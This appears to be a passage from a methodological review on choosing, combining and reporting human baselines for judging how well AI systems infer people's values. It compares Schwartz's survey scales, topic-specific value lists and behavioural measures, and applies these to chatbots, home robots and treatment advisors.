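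Annotators can't read all 59,461 comments in an afternoon, so a program chooses which ones each annotator sees. It represents each comment as a list of 768 numbers, and comments with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then picks the comment that differs most from those the group has seen and from the values the annotator has noted. The annotator decides what value might lie behind the comment and adds it to a personal list with a name and some keywords. She stops when new comments no longer change her list.

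Three annotators then merge their lists. The program shows them the two most similar values first, and the annotator who wrote each one explains what she meant by it. The group can merge the two, reword them to make the difference clearer, or leave them alone. Finally, the annotators check each value against Schwartz's description of what values are, except for his requirement that they apply across situations. They also write a goal for each value that states what holding it means.

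Two groups of three researchers did this for both topics. Individual reading took a little over an hour per topic, and merging took about two hours. The four final lists had 9 to 14 values each. The energy lists included landscape preservation, energy independence and regional benefits, and the COVID-19 lists included mental health, economic security and belonging to a group.

Some entries hardly look like values. One of the energy lists includes "inevitability" and "technical reliability", and it is hard to see inevitability as a goal that guides someone's choices. Another entry, "distrust", stands for the view that governments and large companies shouldn't solve problems on citizens' behalf, which is closer to a political attitude. The method identifies what people care about in a debate, and some of those concerns are narrower than values.

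### General and specific values compared

Liscio and colleagues compared their lists with Schwartz's ten values. Two graduate students with a background in policy, who didn't know which list each value came from, rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about it. Another 72 people, recruited online, judged how clear the values were and used them to label 100 comments on each topic. Three people labeled each comment with each list.

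| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Usefulness for policy | Values made for the topic rated higher than Schwartz's, with a large difference for both topics |
| Clarity | COVID-19 values about as clear as Schwartz's; energy values less clear |
| Pairs that people found hard to tell apart | Schwartz 11.1%, COVID-19 14.3%, energy 22.5% |
| Agreement on labels | Higher for the specific values, but low for every list |

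The labelling result matters most for a baseline made of human judgements. Agreement on Schwartz's values was poor on average, and only two of the ten reached the level statisticians call "fair". Many of the specific values reached it, and a few did much better. The specific lists had an advantage because they came from the same collections of comments that people labelled. Such lists are meant to fit their material, but this leaves open how well the COVID-19 values would fit comments on the next epidemic.

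The usefulness ratings are weaker evidence. There were only two raters, both had already taken part in an earlier version of the experiment, and they discussed their disagreements before giving their final ratings. They also rated how helpful the information would be, not whether it led to better decisions. Nobody tested whether a resident's ranking of landscape preservation and energy independence predicts her view on wind turbines better than her PVQ-RR scores do. It probably does, but a test would have to show this to justify using the specific list as a baseline for an AI.

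The two groups of annotators also produced different lists from the same comments. Both COVID-19 lists included autonomy, but "nuclear family" was only on one and "acceptance of misbehaviour" was only on the other. Liscio and colleagues measured the overlap between two values as the number of comments that people labelled with both, divided by the number labelled with either. Every value overlapped with at least one on the other group's list, though a single shared comment would be enough for that. An AI could therefore score well against one group's list and badly against the other's, even if it understood the citizens equally well in both cases.

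### From a list to a person's scores

A list of values becomes a baseline for individuals once they rank the values themselves. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants fill in the PVQ-21 once and then consider questions on particular topics. For each question, they pick the relevant values from a list made for it, add any that are missing and rank them by importance. They separately report what they think their community expects, which helps distinguish their own values from social norms.

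Letting people add values captures some that a fixed questionnaire lacks, but it makes comparison harder. If one woman ranks five values and another ranks seven, including two she added herself, a researcher can compute a profile correlation for each but can't compare the women on every value. The researcher also can't tell how reliable a ranking is without asking for it again some weeks later.

### Closer fit, weaker comparison

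Researchers can use the PVQ-RR's norms from 49 cultural groups to tell whether a score is unusual. Scales made for one field seldom have such norms. Riches and colleagues published averages by age, education and relationship status, but 73% of their sample had a degree and 89% were white. They suspect that the women with the least autonomy didn't take part. An average-profile guesser built from these figures might do badly in a clinic whose patients differ from the women in the sample.

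Local changes make results even harder to pool. *Relationship, partner factors and stigma are associated with safer conception information* reports that researchers in Botswana dropped the question about an unplanned pregnancy because abortion is illegal there and adoption is rare. They also let women answer that "someone else" had the final say, since parents or in-laws sometimes do. In Malawi, *Assessing the relationship between reproductive autonomy and contraceptive use in rural Malawi* tested a version with only the coercion and communication items. *Abortion knowledge, attitudes and reproductive autonomy among university students in Austria* scored answers from 0 instead of 1 and included men.

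Each change makes sense in its own setting, but as a result, a raw score of 2 on decision making is the middle of the scale in one study and the top in another. Even after rescaling, the Botswana scores come from different questions. This makes it hard to tell with this scale whether an AI understands British women better than Botswanan women.

### Translating one framework into another

Researchers sometimes translate answers from one framework into another to get both fit and comparability. Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying human values from goal models*, did this by hand for a European project on digital care for older adults. The project's partners had drawn diagrams of what the system should do and how its users should feel. Five analysts matched the feelings to Schwartz's values, first alone and then in workshops, where they settled each disagreement through discussion.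 They found nine of the ten values, and nearly 45% of the matches were to security or self-direction.

The value that best matched a feeling depended on who had the feeling. Feeling "informed" pointed to different values for an older adult and for a relative who cares for one, because they need to know different things. A translation based on words alone will miss this. Discussion produces a single answer but hides how uncertain people were about it. The two people who independently labelled each text for Chetvergov and colleagues agreed on only 62.4% of the texts.

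Translation can also lose the distinction that made a specific framework useful. Liscio and colleagues found that universalism matched several of the energy values at once. Sustainability and landscape preservation could both plausibly count towards it. A resident who wants wind turbines and a neighbour who wants to protect the view might then get the same universalism score, even though they disagree about the only decision the council has to make.

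In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used World Values Survey answers from about 95,000 people as a human baseline for Schwartz's ten values. They asked five language models which of the values each survey question touches, and kept those that most of the models chose. They treated a unanimous vote as the highest level of confidence. Language models can match survey questions to values much faster than people can, but they can also all make the same mistake.

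In their own example, all five models chose stimulation and conformity for a question about how important friends are in a person's life. Schwartz's earlier survey has an item for "true friendship", which Iqbal and colleagues list under benevolence. Stimulation and conformity also lie on roughly opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so it would be odd for one answer to be good evidence of both. The five models probably learned from much of the same text, so their votes aren't independent.

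The error affects people's scores. Zhang and colleagues convert each answer to a number from 0 to 1, with 1.00 for "very important" and 0.33 for "not very important", and average the numbers for all the questions assigned to a value. Suppose ten questions count towards stimulation. If two men give the same answers except that one calls friends "very important" and the other "not very important", their stimulation scores will differ by 0.067, and their conformity scores will differ by some amount too. One such mistake has little effect, but similar questions are likely to be misassigned in similar ways. A larger sample won't average out these errors as it would random noise, because they wrongly raise the score of everyone who cares about friends.

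The published formula also leaves out within-person centring. Almost a quarter of the respondents fell into a group with low scores on all ten values, which Zhang and colleagues call "quiet conformists". Some of them may just give low ratings to everything.

An AI that shares the translators' misconceptions would appear accurate, while one that correctly links a man's devotion to his friends with benevolence would score lower. Before using a translated baseline, researchers should have people who know Schwartz's theory check the assignments without seeing the models' votes. They should also give both questionnaires to a few hundred people and measure how closely the translated scores match the same people's PVQ-RR scores.

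## Choosing and combining baselines when they disagree

A survey and a record of choices can produce two different value profiles for the same person, and a study then has to decide which one the AI should match. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected both kinds of data from the same people. They recruited 55 people in the US and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. The participants answered the 40-item PVQ, then made about 107 choices between courses of action in situations from other people's Reddit posts asking for advice.

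In one situation, a separated parent is upset that an ex is taking their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend's house without discussing it first. The parent could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle, or remind the ex of the family's traditions. Two language models wrote options like these, with each option meant to express a different one of Schwartz's ten original values. Experts who checked 50 questions correctly identified the action meant to express a given value 91.3% of the time, so the labels seem mostly accurate. A participant's score for a value is the share of their choices that were actions labeled with that value.

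Huang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between the survey and the choices, which they see as a gap between knowing and acting. But they calculated it from group averages, pairing the participants' average survey score for each of the ten values with how often participants chose that value on average. With only ten pairs, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8.

We also can't learn much about individuals from the figure. Suppose the options for tradition are usually clumsy, so hardly anyone picks them. The group's average survey answers and average choices will then differ on tradition, even if the people who rate it highest in the survey also pick it most often. Something like this may have happened, because the participants' average choices correlated at 0.99 with those of ten language models, perhaps because some options were better advice. The researchers had two profiles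 for every participant, so they could have reported a correlation for each person.

Those correlations would have been noisy. Five scenarios appeared twice with the options in a different order, and participants gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. With four options, random answers would match 25% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.59. Each value was available in only about 43 questions, so a person's rate of choosing it has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points.

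The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to go through with the awkward meeting with an ex. The scenarios are therefore more like a second self-report than a record of how people act on their values, though they provide more context than a survey.

### Why baselines disagree

Noise in either measure is the simplest explanation for the disagreement. Research on risk-taking has tested this explanation on a much larger scale than any study of values. Researchers have asked people how willing they are to take risks and how often they do risky things, and have watched them choose between gambles. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 such measures from 579,114 people.

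Reliability was 0.61 for stated willingness and only 0.25 for gambles and similar tasks. If the two measured the same thing apart from noise, they would correlate at √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39. The average correlation between different types of measure was about 0.1 or less, so noise can't explain most of the gap. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life, such as driving or investment, explained 11.2% of the variation in how strongly they correlated, while their reliability explained less than 1%.

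Surveys and laboratory tasks may well disagree, then, because they cover different amounts of behaviour. A survey asks about life in general, while a task is usually done in one sitting. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* notes that even a questionnaire about the past four weeks covers much more behaviour than a single session. Many tasks are also poor at measuring differences between people because their designers wanted everyone to react alike to a change in conditions, so the results vary little from person to person.

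The situation and the cost can differ too. According to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, values affect behaviour only when something activates them. A man who cares about nature may not think about it when a colleague books him a flight, and even if he does, he may not be able to afford the train.

Self-flattery and a real difference in what the baselines measure are the remaining explanations. The table shows how researchers could tell them all apart.

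| Explanation | Typical pattern | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaps go in both directions and change from one occasion to the next | Repeat both measures |
| Mismatch of breadth | A general survey disagrees with a few particular acts | Ask about that area of life, or average many acts |
| Mismatch of situation or cost | People act on the value only when they think of it or can afford to | Add a reminder or lower the cost |
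| Self-flattery | Survey scores are too high for admired values and too low for unpopular ones | Compare anonymous answers with answers that people expect to discuss |
| Two different things | The gap is stable and survives the other tests | See whether each baseline predicts something that the other doesn't |

More than one explanation can apply to the same person. The historian who cares about nature but does little for it might do more if it took less time. Some of the gap between what she cares about and what she does could remain even then, because caring about something isn't the same as working for it.

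Researchers should also check that a gap is too large to be noise before trying to explain it. The interface that Yun and colleagues built for their interviews showed a "value conflict" warning when the survey and the model differed by more than a set amount. In one example, the gap was 1.14 points. A PVQ-RR score has a standard error of about half a point, and if the other estimate is equally imprecise, the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7. Gaps of up to about 1.4 points, or two standard errors, could then easily be noise. Even with a threshold of 1.4, noise alone would trigger about one warning per person across 19 values.

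### Trusting what people say or what they do

People can regret how they act. A man who looks at his phone throughout dinner may think his family matters far more than his messages and wish he acted that way. An AI that learned his values from his behavior would help him do more of what he regrets. Philosophers describe the priorities he would stand by after thinking about them as "reflectively endorsed", and only he can report them.

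A questionnaire that takes four to eight minutes doesn't involve much reflection. If researchers trust self-report because people endorse it, they should give people time to think, show them their profile and let them correct it before introducing the AI's estimate.

Self-report also covers values that people haven't yet had to act on. Someone who has never been seriously ill has no record of choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one, but she can still answer a question about it. Her answer may be a poor forecast. *How people know their risk preference* explains that people draw on their own experience to work out what they prefer, and she has no experience of this choice. Self-report is the only baseline for such values, but it is probably also least accurate for them.

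The main argument for using behaviour as a baseline is that acting on a value can require a sacrifice. Anyone can claim to care about strangers, but giving them a month's pay is harder. However, a month's pay is a larger sacrifice for some people than for others, and one act can serve many values.

It is also harder for people to make themselves look better through six months of purchases than through their answers to a questionnaire. This argument works for long records of ordinary life, but much less well for a short task under observation. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that, among students at low-income French schools, a behavioural task predicted relevant outcomes less well than questionnaires did. The questionnaire that teachers filled in about their students had the highest correlation with behaviour and school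 results, although researchers had expected it to be the worst method. These results concern skills rather than values, but they are a reason not to assume that observed behaviour is always the better evidence.

Self-report is the better default for measuring a person's general priorities because it is more reliable than short behavioural tasks, and many values show up little in everyday behaviour. For six values, Skimina and colleagues found only weak patterns, mainly in what people did less often, which is easy to miss in a log of actions.

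The AI's purpose can override this default. If the AI only has to predict what people will do, their behavior is the right standard. An assistant that acts on someone's behalf should be judged mainly by what that person endorses, since people can reasonably object to a system that serves habits they are trying to break.

### Ways to combine baselines

The safest approach is to report the AI's agreement with each baseline separately, along with how well the baselines agree with each other. Koo and colleagues warn against treating expressed values as a noisy measure of an underlying trait, so a difference from a person's general priorities isn't necessarily an error.

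Averaging the baselines would hide disagreements between them. If a woman's score for valuing nature is +1.1 based on a survey and −0.9 based on her conduct, her average is +0.1. A woman who scores +0.1 on both has the same average, although only the first woman's conduct conflicts with her survey answers.

A shared-factor model merges measures more carefully, by separating what several measures have in common from what is specific to some of them. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* draws on a model of 39 measures of risk-taking, which had one general factor and seven narrower ones, such as health and traffic. The general factor accounted for 61% of the variation the model explained. Its retest reliability over six months was 0.85 in a subset of 109 people, higher than that of the behavioural measures.

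A reliable general factor is a good baseline for what the measures share, but it would leave out the historian's gap between caring and acting. The method also needs at least three measures, because two provide only one correlation, which many combinations of strong and weak measures would explain.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table that crosses several traits with several methods of measuring them. *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* explains that they thought every test score reflects both the trait and the procedure for measuring it. To separate the two, researchers can measure a trait such as courage both by asking people about themselves and by asking their friends and colleagues.

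This invented table shows correlations across people for nature and tradition, two values that should be only weakly related because they are nearly 90 degrees apart on Schwartz's circle. The AI's estimates from chats are the third method.

| | Survey: nature | Survey: tradition | Conduct: nature | Conduct: tradition | AI: nature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey: tradition | 0.30 | | | | |
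| Conduct: nature | 0.35 | 0.05 | | | |
| Conduct: tradition | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 | | |
| AI: nature | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 | |
| AI: tradition | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Correlations between different methods' measurements of the same value should be clearly above zero. Here they range from 0.20 to 0.50. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, which applies this approach to two value questionnaires, gives a typical range of 0.30 to 0.50. Same-value correlations should also be higher than correlations between different values, whether those values are measured with the same method or different ones.

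The survey and conduct pass this test. Their scores for the same value correlate at 0.35 and 0.40, while scores for different values correlate at only 0.05 across the two methods and at 0.30 and 0.15 within them. The AI does worse because its estimates for nature and tradition correlate with each other at 0.40, more strongly than either correlates with conduct. It may be rating some people high on everything. Its estimate for nature also correlates at 0.25 with survey scores for tradition, perhaps because people who describe themselves warmly in chats also tick higher answers in surveys.

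The same table shows how a shared-factor model can go wrong. For three measures, the squared correlation between the survey and the factor is 0.35 × 0.50 / 0.20 = 0.875, so the correlation is 0.94, compared with only 0.37 for conduct. The survey looks almost perfect only because it agrees with the AI. Both may depend on how people describe themselves, and if so, the factor includes their shared error. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't use the AI's estimates to build the baseline they will test it against.

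### Asking people about the conflict

When baselines disagree about someone, researchers can ask for the reasons behind a choice. Two participants in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* gave nearly the same answer, that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation, but their explanations reflected different value priorities. One, from Singapore, stressed that information should be accurate and verifiable.

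Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, studied conflicts between people's choices and their written reasons in a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy. In 2020, 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice in writing. Annotators labelled the values in their 3,229 explanations, and the researchers used the five most common values.

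To infer values from the points alone, they treated a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 explanations for that policy mentioned it. A person's score for a value was the total points she gave to the relevant policies. The obvious weakness of this method is that cost-effectiveness came first or joint first for everyone, because it was relevant to all six policies.

Their rule is that reasons outrank choices when the two conflict. It comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. If a woman weighed her values before dividing her points, the values that mattered should appear in her explanation. Suppose she gave 20 points each to large-scale energy generation in a few places and to making the municipality a major energy supplier, and wrote only about the landscape when explaining both.

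| Value | Score from points alone | Score after her reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 60 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

The rule stops counting these points towards any value that ranked above the one she mentioned. Cost-effectiveness therefore loses 40 points. Cooperation loses 20, because it was relevant to becoming a supplier but not to large-scale generation. Nature and landscape now comes first.

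Liscio and colleagues tested the rule with two evaluators, who read participants' points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the best combination of rules matched them 2.64 times as often as the points alone did. Using only the explanations worked almost as well as the best combination.

The evaluators were themselves a weak baseline. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, with a kappa of 0.247. They had also read the explanations, which gave an advantage to any method that relies on explanations. People sometimes give respectable reasons for choices they made on other grounds. If a man wants cheap electricity but writes about the landscape, the rule replaces his actual motive with the one he stated.

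The researchers envisioned a system that would resolve conflicts by contacting the participants whose points and explanations disagreed most. It would ask whether it had understood their explanations correctly, and if it had, they could revise their points or add a reason. The researchers only simulated this, using the annotators' labels in place of the participants' answers. In the simulation, choosing people by the size of the conflict improved the estimates no faster than choosing them at random.

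One likely cause is that the system tended to pick people who had written little. A person who mentions one value once leaves all the others tied, and a ranking full of ties differs a lot from one based on 100 points. The system treated missing information as a contradiction. Researchers should therefore check that both baselines have evidence about a value before asking someone to explain a conflict.

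### A procedure for choosing

These steps would avoid most of the problems above:

1. Name the target. Decide whether the AI should estimate general priorities, enacted values or expressed values, and what anyone will do with the estimate.
2. Choose the primary baseline in advance, along with the statistic and the size of gap that counts as a conflict. With two unrelated baselines and a 5% significance level for each, an AI with no ability has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one test. Researchers who choose afterwards can report the one it passed.
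3. Collect the baseline before participants see any of the AI's output, and repeat at least part of it later to measure reliability.
4. Add a second baseline with different errors. Another questionnaire will share many of the first one's faults, while a friend's ratings may not. Elster and colleagues cite research showing that people judge the values of friends and relatives fairly accurately.
5. Score some guesses that use no information about the person, including random answers and the average profile. Also score the AI's estimates after assigning them to the wrong people.
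6. Keep the original answers when people explain or resolve a conflict, and record any revision separately.

### How AI explanations change the baseline

Participants in the study by Yun and colleagues filled in the PVQ-RR before the interview, so the AI's explanations couldn't affect those answers. Several would have answered differently afterwards. One man realised from the model's reasoning that he had misunderstood some of the questions. A woman asked what "power over resources" meant and said she would have answered as the model had under the new interpretation.

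These revisions probably made the baseline better. The explanations cleared up what the items meant, and the participants could check that against the wording.

The case is different for the man who didn't mention national security, which the model interpreted as indifference. When he read its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The chats contained no evidence about the value, so the fluency of the explanation probably persuaded him. He also came to think that the model sometimes captured his real views better than his own answers did, for example about his wish to be rich. He may have discovered something about himself, or he may have been persuaded again.

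If these participants had answered the survey only after the interview, all of them would have agreed more closely with the model, and nobody could have told how much of the increase came from correcting misunderstandings and how much from persuasion. A later study could measure persuasion by showing people equally fluent explanations for scores the AI did not give, and debriefing them afterwards. If people move towards those scores just as readily, their agreement with the real explanations is weak evidence that the AI inferred their values correctly.

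Yun and colleagues recommend explanations that include reasons against the AI's inference, show how uncertain it is and link to the messages behind it. Such explanations should help people reject a bad inference. People still need to record their own answers before seeing the explanation, because even a balanced one tells them what the AI inferred.

### Sampling and reporting

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They found that these often lack the rigour and documentation needed to support claims that a model outperforms people. They offer a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines. Because the baselines they reviewed usually measure performance, only some of the advice applies to baselines about values.

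Sampling matters in both cases. The results of Yun and colleagues may not hold for retired people or for people who dislike chatbots. Under the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard, developers should describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human test and the AI's. A value study should similarly report whether people saw definitions that the model lacked, and whether the survey covered the same period as the chats. Under the same standard, developers without a human baseline should explain why and provide another reference point. This would suit studies of old blogs whose authors nobody can survey.

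Requirements about qualifications don't carry over to value profiles, except when outside readers judge a text. People don't need qualifications to have values, whereas a chemist may be better qualified than a novice to answer a chemistry question. Paying people for high scores also makes no sense for value profiles.

Testing more people makes an estimate of average human performance more precise, but a person's value profile becomes more precise only if that person answers more questions or answers the same ones again. A study of 1,000 people who each took a short survey once can therefore describe the group well and still have a poor baseline for each person.

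*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) recommends reporting at least 20 details about baselines made of human judgements. These include how researchers recruited the judges, what instructions the judges received and how far they agreed, all of which can fit in a few sentences. The paper examined language research papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that many left out important details. It gave credit for any mention of a detail, however brief, so the real gaps are probably larger.

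### Three applications

A companion chatbot that stores memories of a user for months should capture her general priorities, so the PVQ-RR is a suitable primary baseline. She should fill it in before she sees any of the chatbot's inferences and again some weeks later. Yun and colleagues warn that chats from a period of exam stress or social anxiety can turn a temporary state into a lasting profile. If her two surveys agree with each other but not with the chatbot's inferences, the chats may come from such a period. A close friend could provide the second baseline, with her consent. If the chatbot also drafts her messages to particular people, it needs a further test for each relationship, using her own judgement of those conversations as the standard.

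A household robot often has to predict when its owner wants help. The primary baseline for these predictions should be behaviour the robot hasn't seen, such as the owner's later requests for help, and the robot should predict this behaviour better than a simple rule that he will do what he did last week. To find out why he acts as he does, researchers could ask him for his reasons on randomly chosen days. Yun and colleagues imagine a robot that draws conclusions about a family's values because the head of the household often plays golf at weekends instead of staying at home. If asked, he might say that he is entertaining clients because his job depends on it.

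The robot's owner may want a different standard for decisions it makes while he is away. If a neighbour asks to borrow the owner's tools, the owner's habits may not show how to respond, and the robot should do what he would endorse. Researchers can describe such cases to him beforehand, record his answers and test the robot against them. They should score these decisions separately from the robot's predictions of his routine.

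An AI that advises a patient on treatment has to infer what she wants from one decision. The best primary baseline is her own ranking of the considerations, such as living longer or having less pain. She should give it after a clinician has explained the options but before the AI offers its estimate, because a fluent account of her supposed values could influence which treatment she chooses. Her past conduct is poor evidence here because she may have missed appointments for lack of transport, and she may never have faced such a decision before.

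A relative could rank the same considerations separately to provide a second baseline with different errors, although relatives may have their own stake in the outcome. Asking the patient again a few days later would show whether her priorities have settled. The comparison should also include the most common ranking among patients facing the same decision. If the AI and the patient disagree, her recorded answer should stand unless she changes it herself. If she hasn't made up her mind, the AI should report that it can't tell what she wants, and a study should count that as correct.
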